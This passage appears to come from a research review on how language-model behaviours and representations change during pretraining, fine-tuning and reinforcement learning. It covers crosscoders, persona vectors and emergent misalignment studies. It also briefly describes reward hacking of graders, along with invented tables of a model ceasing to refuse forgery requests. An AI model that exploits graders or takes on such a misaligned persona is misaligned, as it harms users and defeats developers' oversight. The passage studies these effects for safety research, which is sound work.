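Researchers can also look for U-shaped learning in language models by examining many checkpoints from training on ordinary text. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) covers 705 checkpoints of models trained on a fixed collection of Chinese books. Each test item paired a grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and a model passed if it assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. For many kinds of grammar, accuracy fell slightly over roughly the first 100 million tokens and then rose.

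The researchers traced one such dip to a pair of questions that translate as "That man will do what?" and "Any man will do what?" Only the question with "that" is grammatical. The models first learned to prefer the phrase "any man" by itself, which lowered their accuracy, and only later took the whole sentence into account. The researchers suggest that models learn local patterns before long-distance ones. But this dip began within the first million tokens, when the models had hardly any grammar to lose. A score that starts near 50%, falls and then rises makes a U on a graph even if the model lacked the skill at the start.

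The early score can also be well above chance for the wrong reason. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions such as which of two countries is larger. They modeled the answers statistically and found that the language models tend to go through three strategies in order.

| Strategy | Choice between France and Brazil, in that order | Accuracy to expect over all pairs |
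|---|---|---|
| Pick the country that training text mentions more often | France | Above 50%, because larger countries tend to get more mentions |
| Pick a country by its place in the question, such as the first | France | 50%, because the test includes each pair in both orders |
| Compare the areas | Brazil | Up to 100% |

A learner that moves through these strategies can start above chance, fall toward 50% and then improve. The accuracy of OLMo 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion weights, fits this pattern. It scored 67% and 68% at its first two checkpoints, between 53% and 60% at 11 of the next 12, and 74% at the end of the main stage of training. The scores are noisy, and Chan and colleagues do not describe them as U-shaped. But if the strategies explain them, many of the correct answers that returned came from a different mechanism than the early ones.

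Many abilities show no dip. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tracked the preference for correct word forms, including verb tenses, in Pythia and OLMo models. On average, the preference rose early and then leveled off, with correct forms 30 to 35 times as probable as incorrect ones. The average could hide a micro U-shape, since dips in individual verbs may not show up in it if they happen at different times.

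Errors can also increase at a transition while correct behavior keeps growing. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. The number of different non-words it produced peaked near step 250 and then collapsed, while the number of different real words grew quickly from about step 250 to step 400. For example, the fragment "yo" became common shortly before "you" did, then declined. The model was producing new letter combinations on the way to longer words, so a count of errors alone could have made it look as if it was getting worse.

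### Must some learners give up a correct answer?

Abandoning a correct answer looks wasteful, so mathematicians have asked whether a better learner could always avoid it. They use E. Mark Gold's 1967 model of language learning. The learner receives the sentences of a language one at a time, in any order, with no ungrammatical examples. After each sentence it guesses a grammar, which is a computer program that generates a set of sentences. It has to succeed on every language in a given class. A U-shape occurs when the learner guesses a correct grammar, switches to an incorrect one, and later returns to a correct one.

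The answer depends on what counts as successful learning. Different programs can generate the same language, so a learner can keep changing its program and still be right.

| What the learner must eventually do | Do some classes of languages require U-shapes? |
|---|---|
| Settle on one correct grammar | No |
| Switch only among a limited number of correct grammars, where the limit is at least two | Yes |
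| Guess only correct grammars, with no limit on how many | Yes |

Lorenzo Carlucci, John Case and colleagues proved the middle result in 2008. A learner that may switch among several correct grammars can learn more classes than one that must settle on a single grammar, but Carlucci, Case and colleagues also showed that it loses this whole advantage without U-shapes. In a 2013 review, Carlucci and Case reported that U-shapes are also necessary for some learners with limited memory.

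These theorems apply to any learner that could run as a computer program, however long it takes. But they show only that such classes exist, and mathematicians constructed those classes for the proofs. Nobody has shown that English verbs, or the tasks of a language model, form a class of this kind. The theorems also cannot predict that a lost behavior will return, because they cover only learners that, by definition, end up with a correct grammar.

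### Why does the correct form come back?

A child who says "goed" still hears "went". *How do we get there?* (2022) gives figures for the parents of eight children who all made such errors. Irregular verbs made up 69 of the 411 different past-tense verbs the parents used, or 17%, but about 73% when common verbs were weighted more heavily.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why this matters. In it, the child uses whichever form is stronger, and each period of hearing "went" strengthens the stored form.

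| Stage | Strength of "went" | Strength of the "-ed" rule | The child says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 2 | 0 | "went" |
| After learning the rule | 2 | 3 | "goed" |
| Later, after hearing "went" often | 5 | 3 | "went" |
| Later, without hearing "went" again | 2 | 3 | "goed" |

The stored form, "went", is as strong when the child starts saying "goed" as it was before. It is dormant, and it becomes dominant again only if the child gets more evidence for it. Real children alternate between the two forms, so the actual competition must be less clear-cut than this.

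Kirov and Cotterell's network likewise saw "clung" as the right answer in every training pass, including those in which it produced "clinged". Chan and colleagues varied the amount of evidence. They trained small models, with 163 million weights, on natural text mixed with sentences stating which of two countries was larger.

| Share of comparison sentences | What the model did after its early preference for frequently mentioned countries |
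|---|---|
| None or 0.01% | Chose by position until the end of training |
| 0.1% | Chose by position, then began to compare areas around step 2,500 |
| 1% | Began to compare areas within the first 1,000 steps, with no position stage |

So a few examples may not be enough to get a model out of a bad strategy. In a separate run with 1% comparison sentences, the researchers left a fifth of the country pairs out of training. The model learned to compare those too, so it had not just memorized the answers.

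Continued training on correct examples is not enough to restore a lost behavior if its replacement also gets those examples right. This was the case in Singh and colleagues' two-layer network, where a constrained strategy displaced in-context learning. Hearing "went", however, exposes an error in the "-ed" rule, which produces "goed". A lost behavior has the best chance of returning when the training data include cases in which its replacement fails.

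Support for a behavior really does stop in animal experiments on extinction. The experimenter no longer rewards a learned response, and the animal stops making it, often suddenly. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe, 2025) explains that the animal suppresses the response but does not unlearn it. The response returns quickly when the experimenter rewards it again. Some recovery can also happen without a reward. Ivan Pavlov found that dogs that had stopped salivating at a signal often started again after a rest.

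Extinction shows that a behavior can stay available for some time after reinforcement ends. But animal brains may protect old learning in ways that ordinary gradient descent does not. Durstewitz and colleagues contrast extinction with artificial networks, which tend to forget earlier solutions when they learn new tasks. A network's old behavior may survive in suppressed form for a while, as many facts did in Palit and colleagues' experiment, but it may also be lost permanently.

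Children's recovery of correct past-tense forms is therefore a precedent only when training still contains evidence for the old behavior. If a language model stops refusing to forge doctor's notes and its training contains no more such requests, it lacks that evidence, just as a child would if they never heard "went" again.

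## How can a behavior's internal representation be followed through training?

Tests of behavior can miss a change in the mechanism that produces it, so researchers also look inside the network for the representation that the behavior depends on. This is often feasible at a single checkpoint. A transformer's internal activity at each token is a list of numbers, and many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of such lists. If a direction represents deception, researchers can measure how active it is, remove it, or add more of it.

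Following a representation through training is difficult because a direction that represents a concept at one checkpoint may not represent it at the next. Suppose a network has only two internal units, and at step 10,000 the first is active for requests that involve deception. By step 20,000, the second unit is active for those requests instead, and the later layers have adjusted, so the behavior is the same. A researcher who kept measuring the first unit would conclude that the concept had disappeared. If that unit now responded to legal language, the researcher might also wrongly record deception in contracts.

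### Four ways to compare checkpoints

Researchers can train a new probe at each checkpoint, apply one fixed direction to all of them, or use a feature dictionary. A feature dictionary is a large set of directions, called features, and the network's activity on a given token is roughly the sum of a few of them. Researchers don't have to choose which concepts to look for in advance. They usually build the dictionary by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds the activity from as few features as possible.

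| Method | What it can follow | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A new probe at each checkpoint | Whether the information is present in any direction | The network may not use the information |
| One fixed direction for all checkpoints | Whether that direction is still active or still has an effect | The concept may have moved to another direction |
| Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards | Many features at once | Two dictionaries may divide the same activity differently |
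| One dictionary trained on several checkpoints | Many features, with the same numbering throughout | Training the dictionary can hide weak features |

Matching features between dictionaries trained separately on each checkpoint is error-prone. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that dictionaries trained from different random starting points learn partly different features. A feature without a match may therefore reflect a difference between the dictionaries rather than between the checkpoints.

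### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on several checkpoints at once. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders with 16,384 features to compare two or three checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and BLOOM 1B, a multilingual model. They ran the same text through every checkpoint and recorded the middle layer's activity, written *x_c* for checkpoint *c*.

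The crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder for each checkpoint. The encoders' outputs add up to one shared list of feature strengths, *f*, from which each decoder rebuilds the activity of its own checkpoint:

*f* = ReLU(Σ_c *W*_enc^c *x_c* + *b*_enc)

*x̂_c* = *W*_dec^c *f* + *b*_dec^c

Each *W* is a matrix of learned weights, each *b* is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Column *i* of a decoder matrix is the direction of feature *i* at that checkpoint. A feature keeps its number throughout, but its direction can change, and its column shrinks to zero at a checkpoint where the crosscoder doesn't need it. Training minimizes the loss

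*L* = Σ_c ‖*x_c* − *x̂_c*‖² + Σ_c Σ_i *f_i* ‖*W*_dec,i^c‖

The first term measures how badly the crosscoder reconstructs the activations. The second penalizes each feature in proportion to its contribution at each checkpoint, which keeps most features inactive on any given token.

This penalty can make the crosscoder miss a weak feature. Suppose a feature contributes *s* to a checkpoint's activity, and the crosscoder assigns it a contribution of *u*. If no other features matter, the loss is (*s* − *u*)² + *u*, which is lowest at *u* = *s* − 0.5, or at *u* = 0 if *s* is below 0.5. A feature with actual contributions of 2 and 0.4 at two checkpoints would be assigned 1.5 and 0. It would seem to be gone at the second checkpoint, although a fifth of its strength remained. He et al. used a different penalty, which levels off for large contributions and so doesn't keep pushing them toward zero.

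### Measuring when a feature matters

A feature can be present at a checkpoint without affecting the answers. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measured each feature's effect on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". They started from the difference

*m* = log *p*(wrong verb) − log *p*(correct verb)

The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the increase in *m* when the feature is set to zero. A positive value means that the feature was helping. For three checkpoints, the relative indirect effect gives each checkpoint's share of the total:

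RelIE = (|IE₁|, |IE₂|, |IE₃|) / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

In Pythia 1B, feature 1067 responds to the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans". Its relative indirect effects at 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens are 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15. The indirect effects below are invented values that give these published shares.

| Training tokens | Indirect effect (invented) | Odds of the correct verb without the feature | Share of the total |
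|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.79 | Divided by 2.2 | 0.53 |
| 4 billion | 0.49 | Divided by 1.6 | 0.33 |
| 286 billion | 0.22 | Divided by 1.2 | 0.15 |

The effects add up to 1.50, so the first checkpoint's share is 0.79/1.50, or 0.53. The published shares add up to 1.01 because of rounding. The feature mattered most at the first checkpoint, and its influence then faded. The shares don't show how much the feature mattered compared with others, since effects ten times as large would give the same three numbers. They also ignore the sign, so a feature that helped at one checkpoint and hurt at another could look steady.

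Bayazit and colleagues estimated each feature's effect from gradients instead of switching the feature off. They acknowledge that this method doesn't strictly guarantee a causal relationship, although earlier work found that such estimates agree well with real interventions.

### Features that change after accuracy levels off

Pythia 1B's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens and then stayed stable, but the model's features kept changing. At 1 billion tokens, the important features often responded to particular words or fragments, such as "woman" or "-ans". By 4 billion tokens, one feature responded to plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". Another feature, which responded to nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", had a relative indirect effect of [0.00, 0.18, 0.82], so most of its influence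 came after accuracy had levelled off.

The other two models followed a similar course. In OLMo 1B, more abstract grammatical features continued to appear until 3 trillion tokens, although accuracy had mostly stopped improving at about 33 billion. BLOOM 1B first had separate features for some grammatical functions in individual languages, and later had more features that were shared across languages. Its accuracy changed little between 55 and 341 billion tokens, but the most important features for different languages came to overlap much more, especially among languages written in the Latin alphabet.

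A feature's influence can also nearly disappear and then return. One Pythia feature that responds to "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at three checkpoints in order. A researcher who compared only the first two would have recorded the feature as lost.

These results don't show a change in disposition. Showing one would require testing whether the more abstract features led to different answers on unfamiliar kinds of sentences. The feature descriptions are also partly subjective, because the researchers wrote them after reading the texts that activated each feature most strongly.

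### Information that the output layer doesn't yet express

He and colleagues' study, from October 2026, followed a different part of the network, the unembedding matrix. This is the readout that turns the final internal activity into a logit for every possible next token. The matrix has one row of weights for each token, and the token's logit is the activity *h* multiplied by its row *w*. If both change between two checkpoints, the logit changes by

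Δ*h* · *w* + *h* · Δ*w* + Δ*h* · Δ*w*

A model may therefore start to prefer the right answer because its internal activity has changed, its readout has changed, or both. To follow the readout, the researchers trained a crosscoder on its rows at 32 checkpoints, which required only the saved weights and no text. In three Pythia models, the readout reorganized most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training.

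Before that reorganization, the model's internal activity could already contain information that its answers didn't show. By step 512, a probe could tell almost perfectly from Pythia 6.9B's final internal activity whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. Even the best of the readouts taken from other intermediate checkpoints did no better on the same activity. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found a similar lag in small networks that learned addition.

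The length of the lag depends partly on how fast the readout learns. He et al. trained small models with 31 million weights that differed only in the readout's learning rate. When the readout learned faster, the models' answers caught up with their internal activity sooner, although their final losses were nearly the same. The point in training when a behavior appears may therefore show when the output layer learned to express something rather than when the rest of the network learned it.

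### Following a persona through pretraining

Researchers have also followed representations of character traits, which are closer to values than grammar is. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. For evil, they had each checkpoint continue descriptions of a harmful character and a harmless one, and kept the coherent continuations that fitted the description. They then subtracted the average activity for the harmless character from that for the harmful one to get a persona vector, a direction that represents the trait.

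They then added each vector to the model's activity while it wrote, a technique called steering. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though humor barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early checkpoints could also steer the finished model, which had been trained as an assistant.

An early direction can therefore still have an effect much later in training, but the representation changed in the meantime. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. That is far above chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine similarity close to 0. But adding the early vector moves the activity only 30% as far along the final direction as adding the final vector does. That overlap might be enough to produce the steering effect even if the rest of the representation had been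 replaced.

The first checkpoint that yields a usable vector shows only the latest point at which the representation could have formed, because the method requires a checkpoint that can write coherent text. The vector also isn't evidence of an evil disposition, since a model needs some representation of cruelty to write a convincing villain and may never act on that representation when it answers as itself.

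### A persona feature that stayed raised

A persona can affect a model's answers after further training. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow flawed task, such as writing insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for its internal cause in GPT-4o. They built a dictionary of 2.1 million features from the pretrained model and applied it unchanged to the model before and after the harmful training. They expected this to work because the training was brief and probably changed most representations little.

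The researchers ranked the features by how much their activity had risen, then steered the model with the top 1,000. The most effective one, which they call the toxic persona feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and subtracting it reduced such answers in the misaligned versions. This is much stronger evidence than a rise in activity alone, because changing the same feature affected the model's answers both before and after the harmful training.

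Wang and colleagues then retrained a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After 35 steps on secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. After 35 steps on correct health advice, the figure was 0.5%, but the toxic persona feature remained more active than it was originally. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. They suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly stops the misalignment from spreading to other topics, while training on the original task reverses more of what the model learned.

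The raised activity could indicate a dormant disposition. It could also reflect the few remaining misaligned answers, or have no effect on behavior. Subtracting the feature from the retrained model would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model then wrote insecure code less often, the feature would still be contributing to that behavior.

The feature's activity could also rise before any misbehavior appeared. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, it increased substantially, but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The feature's activity is therefore useful as a warning, but it doesn't measure how misaligned a model's answers are.

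### Was the persona there before the harmful training?

If harmful training activates an existing persona, researchers should be able to find that persona before the training and use it to control the outcome. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's activity reflected how the prompt described the speaker.

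Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code. In each domain, the four strongest directions of difference defined a subspace, a small region of the model's 5,120-dimensional activity. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, the overlap between domains averaged 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Nadaf extracted the subspace before any harmful training, then intervened on it in several ways:

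| Intervention | Effect on misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from the activity throughout harmful training | Down from 27.7% to 0.0% |
| Remove a random subspace of the same rank throughout training | Almost none (27.5%) |
| Remove the persona subspace only after harmful training | About 36% of the misalignment disappears |
| Remove the subspace from the weight updates during training | Almost none (26.6%, compared with 26.7%) |
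| Add the subspace to the original model's activity | Up from 0% to as much as 45.4% |

The first and last rows support the claim that misalignment uses a persona already in the model. But removing the subspace during training also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad advice, with its score on that task falling from 0.90 to zero. The intervention may have removed the ability to represent any bad character, rather than something specific to misalignment. Nadaf also notes that a grader scored both outcomes on the same alignment scale, so the two results are not independent.

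The weaker effect after training suggests that the subspace matters more for forming the disposition than for expressing it. By then, the model may also express the disposition through other directions, or the intervention may work less well. The subspace also seems to matter because it is part of the activity the model responds to, not because weight updates have to act on it. However, the experiment on weight updates trained fewer parts of the model than the one on activity, so the comparison is not exact.

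Nadaf cites a result from Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt that appears to conflict with the successful prevention. They steered a smaller model away from the persona direction during harmful training, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. Nadaf's method sets the persona's strength to zero whatever the model does, whereas steering subtracts a fixed amount, so training can compensate. For instance, if training on the harmful data would produce a strength of 2 and steering subtracts 3, the model can learn to produce 5. When the steering stops, the persona's strength is then 5 instead of 2. Drake and Eberstadt suggest a similar explanation, but they had only one run per condition and used a different fine-tuning method.

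It is also unclear whether Nadaf's subspace formed during pretraining or during later assistant training, because Nadaf extracted it from a model that had already been through both. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' early vectors make pretraining plausible, but they come from a different model.

### What a surviving representation does not prove

A representation can persist after it stops controlling behavior. If a model still recognizes forgery requests but now complies with them, a probe that detects these requests will be as accurate as it was when the model refused.

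A representation that seems to have disappeared may still be there. A crosscoder's penalty can hide a weak feature, and a concept can move away from the direction researchers are following. Nadaf cites an experiment in which Runjin Chen and colleagues penalized a trait's direction during training, but the model came to represent the trait along other directions. A low reading on the original direction would have wrongly suggested that the trait was gone.

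The choice of checkpoints also affects how many features appear to be lost. In He and colleagues' main dictionary for Pythia 1B, 24% of the readout's features were classified as peaking early and then decaying. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the figure fell to 0.02%. Some features may really have faded in those first steps, but a count of lost features means little unless it is reported with the range of checkpoints it covers.

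At minimum, researchers should run a causal test at every checkpoint by finding the representation again, removing it, and checking whether the behavior changes more than it does when they remove a random direction of the same size. The invented results below show why a probe alone isn't enough.

| Checkpoint | Probe accuracy on forgery requests | Requests refused | Refused with the representation removed |
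|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 98% | 95% | 20% |
| Middle | 98% | 95% | 94% |
| Late | 98% | 10% | 10% |

At the early checkpoint, most refusals depend on the representation. At the middle checkpoint, the model refuses just as often, but refusals no longer require the representation, either because a new mechanism has replaced it or because a second mechanism can take over when it is missing. At the late checkpoint, the model still distinguishes the requests it used to refuse from others but complies with most of them.

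Adding the representation at the late checkpoint could show whether it can still produce refusals. This is weaker evidence than removing it, since adding it strongly enough can cause behavior the model would never produce by itself. The researchers would also have to test harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has not recovered its old disposition.

Current tools for interpreting a model's activity are also imperfect. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from its long-standing focus on explaining networks completely to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text now support some of the company's monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. It sees a growing need for them, though, because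 newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, leaving developers less text to check.

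## How abruptly does behavior change in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

Developers shape many of a language model's dispositions after pretraining, by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, behavior can change suddenly because the model learns from its own attempts. A behavior can't be rewarded until it occurs in one of those attempts, but once it succeeds it becomes more frequent, which earns it more reward and makes it more frequent still.

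### A jump from steady growth

Biologists describe this kind of growth with replicator equations, in which a type's share of a population grows according to its relative success. Suppose a new behavior makes up a share *p* of a model's attempts and succeeds at a rate *s*, while the old behavior succeeds at a rate *r*. If each round of training makes the shares proportional to the successes of the round before, the new share is

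*p*′ = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*r*)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the new behavior, *p*/(1 − *p*), by *s*/*r*. If the new behavior always succeeds and the old one succeeds half the time, the odds double. Starting from one attempt in a million, the model changes as follows:

| Round | Share of the new behavior | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50% |
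| 15 | 3% | 52% |
| 17 | 12% | 56% |
| 20 | 51% | 76% |
| 23 | 89% | 95% |

The odds of success double at a constant pace, but the success rate hardly changes for 15 rounds and then rises from 52% to 95% in eight rounds. A behavior that starts in 1% of attempts appears in half of them by round 7. If its starting rate is exactly zero, it remains at zero.

Chance matters more in real training because the model makes a limited number of attempts. With 768 attempts per step, a one-in-a-million behavior appears about once every 1,300 steps. Most of the experiments below use GRPO, in which the model makes a group of attempts at each problem and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt in a group fails, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from that group.

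### A long plateau before success

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) started with problems that a model could not solve. They invented a programming language for a puzzle game about sorting robots by the colored tape they carry, so the model could not have seen solutions. In one family of puzzles, a program had to accept every tape containing a given color sequence. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each.

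Training made no progress when the reward required a program to pass every test. The researchers then spent about 100 warm-up steps giving partial credit for each test passed, before returning to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of the programs passed every test. Then the rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

The curve counts only complete solutions, so it would not show programs getting closer to one. But the same all-or-nothing rule set the reward, so it helped cause the jump as well as affecting how it looks on a graph. Sun and colleagues saw similar jumps in a larger model, Nemotron-14B, and when models wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls. On a harder puzzle family, the warm-up never led to a complete solution. One run also collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered its task. Sun and colleagues examined only the models' outputs,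 so the jumps do not show that one mechanism replaced another.

Whether learning stalls like this also depends on the other problems in the training mix. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyzed a simplified transformer that carries out a chain of steps and is rewarded only for the right final answer. If such a model gets each step right 98% of the time, it solves 90% of five-step problems and 67% of 20-step problems, but only about one in 600 million 1,000-step problems. A model trained on five- and 20-step problems can therefore keep improving, while one trained on five- and 1,000-step problems gets almost no reward from the long ones.

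Huang and colleagues proved that progress is steady when lengths span a smooth range, but large gaps between lengths cause long plateaus followed by jumps. Experiments on multiplying numbers of different lengths fit this pattern. In their theoretical model, only the attention layer learns, and it applies the same method to longer and longer chains. A sudden rise in reward can therefore come from a single mechanism that gradually becomes more reliable.

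### How many successes does a new behavior need?

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, 2026) measured how often a behavior must succeed before reinforcement learning strengthens it. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games in which an obstacle, such as a locked chest, blocks the exit. The usual tool, a key, works 80% of the time. In a few games the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will open it. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice.

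The researchers varied how often the original games showed players switching tools in time, then applied reinforcement learning. When the models already switched fairly often, training usually taught them to do it reliably. When switching was very rare, training reduced its probability by between a quarter and a half. The key usually worked, so using it again kept earning rewards. A useful disposition can therefore fade in reinforcement learning because the model seldom acts on it, even though the reward would favor it.

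The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch tools was the number of groups expected to contain at least one attempt that switched and won. One run in ten learned to switch with 10 such groups, half did with about 35, and nine in ten did with 80.

An example with an invented success rate shows how group size affects the number of groups that contain a win. Suppose the lock has changed in 5% of problems, and the model switches and wins in 1% of its attempts at those problems. In 102,400 total attempts, it would win about 51 times on average. With groups of four, those wins would fall into about 50 groups. With groups of 256, they would fall into only about 18, because many would share a group. In the actual experiment, nine of ten runs with groups of four learned to switch, compared with one of ten with groups of 256.

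More training also helped. At one level of rarity, no run had learned to switch, but 15 of 20 did with four to eight times as many attempts. A behavior may therefore be absent at the end of a run only because the run was too short. This may also explain why models in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did not learn to exploit a grader's preference for a certain tone in one task or for a certain format in another. The researchers suspect that the models rarely produced those styles, but they had not tested this with longer training.

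Most of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' 210 runs ended in one of two ways. In 138, the model learned to switch tools for none of the nine obstacles tested, and in 53 it learned to switch for all nine. Only 19 runs fell in between. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. This looks like a general disposition to change tools after failure, which a mechanism shared by all the obstacles would explain, but the researchers did not look inside the models. Their count compares the final states of many runs, so it does not show how abruptly any one model changed. They also counted an obstacle as learned if the probability of switching rose by just over 5 percentage points, so "all nine" can include small changes.

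### When a new strategy appears

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer on an artificial grammar with rules such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", which let them check every step the model wrote. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the right symbol. On the harder problems, the model did not have enough space to write out every step.

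The model could save space with macros, which combine several rules in one step. For example, if single rules turn "bae" into "bc" and then "a", a macro can replace "bae" with "a" directly. At first, successful solutions mostly used single rules. Macro use began to rise around iteration 5,000 and overtook single-rule use around iteration 12,500. Steps that applied several independent rules at once became common later.

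By classifying each step, the researchers showed that the procedure the model wrote out changed, not only its score. They did not identify the circuits behind this change. The model shifted gradually from one strategy to another over about 7,500 iterations, although the researchers call this a phase transition. The count of macros has no pass mark that could create an artificial jump.

The new strategy also depended on what the model had learned earlier. Macros appeared sooner and more often when pretraining had included many reductions in a row. When pretraining had the same share of reductions but fewer in a row, the model rarely developed macros. The new strategy therefore seems to build on earlier procedures instead of replacing them with something unrelated.

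Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on its own successful solutions. This produced some macros but many more invalid shortcuts, because a solution can reach the right answer despite a bad step, and fine-tuning copies that step along with the rest. Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, so it discourages steps that are more common in failures than in successes.

### One style displaces the others

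Reinforcement learning can also change the balance between behaviors that a model already has. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on sets of solved math problems written in recognizably different styles. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 each use a different style of computer code, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. The researchers then rewarded the models for correct answers to grade-school math problems.

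A model with 150 million weights, trained on all three collections, came to write almost only in the TinyGSM style within the first epoch. This change coincided with the largest gain in accuracy. The researchers counted the answers in each style, so the shift did not come from all-or-nothing scoring. An epoch contains many updates, however, so the change may have taken more than one step.

The most common initial style does not always become dominant. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but ended up using TinyGSM, which was more accurate, as the replicator calculation predicts. A second model, which had seen twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 material in pretraining, began with a similar mix of styles. TinyGSM was again more accurate, but the model shifted to OpenMathInstruct1 and its overall accuracy fell. The calculation cannot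 explain that outcome. It treats the styles as independent, with fixed success rates, but in a real network they share weights and their success rates change during training.

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues increased the KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original output probabilities. The model then kept some answers in ordinary language and reached similar accuracy. The preferred style also varied with model size, and models with a billion weights tended to favor ordinary language. A habit that occurs mainly in a style the model stops using could disappear with that style, even if the developers never meant to remove the habit. Zhao and colleagues did not examine circuits or test whether the missing styles were dormant.

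### When does emergent misalignment begin?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code to find out when emergent misalignment begins. For the open models, they measured the intended skill and broader misalignment at about eight checkpoints over 40 steps. To test for misalignment, they had each model complete 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model graded the completions. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code.

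Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both of their runs, and three others did in one run. In the seven affected runs, the models had already learned most of the coding task at the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared:

| Model | Run | Last safe step | Share of the task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Second | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Second | 36 | 98.5% |
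| Qwen3-235B | First | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Second | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Second | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Second | 28 | 87.2% |

The average is 93%. In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have avoided detectable misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill.

The onset of misalignment is less certain than the table suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein called a checkpoint safe if it did not differ significantly from the copy trained on secure code. A small but real difference may not reach significance, so misalignment may have begun earlier. They also searched backward from the end for the latest safe checkpoint, which biases the estimated onset late if the scores fluctuate. In the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, misalignment stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply, but the checkpoints were several steps apart, so the rise may have taken one update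 or a few.

The timing also depended on the subject. When they fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all became misaligned, on average after learning 38.6% of the task. No model could be stopped early enough to avoid misalignment and still keep 90% of the skill. The test for misalignment includes questions about harm and safety, which are much closer to bad medical advice than to insecure code. A model can therefore seem to become misaligned early or late depending on how closely the test resembles the training data.

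Other evidence points to gradual growth. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared training loss with misalignment across several models and subjects. Misalignment usually increased logarithmically as the loss fell, with some fluctuations. Because loss can drop within a few steps, misalignment that rises smoothly as loss falls may look like a jump when plotted against time.

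This may be consistent with the finding that misalignment comes after most of the task learning. Schreiber and Goldstein measured task learning by testing for insecure code, and the loss can keep falling after that score levels off. But Zhang and colleagues found less encouraging results for prevention. When they trained on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, no run was substantially less misaligned at a similar or lower loss.

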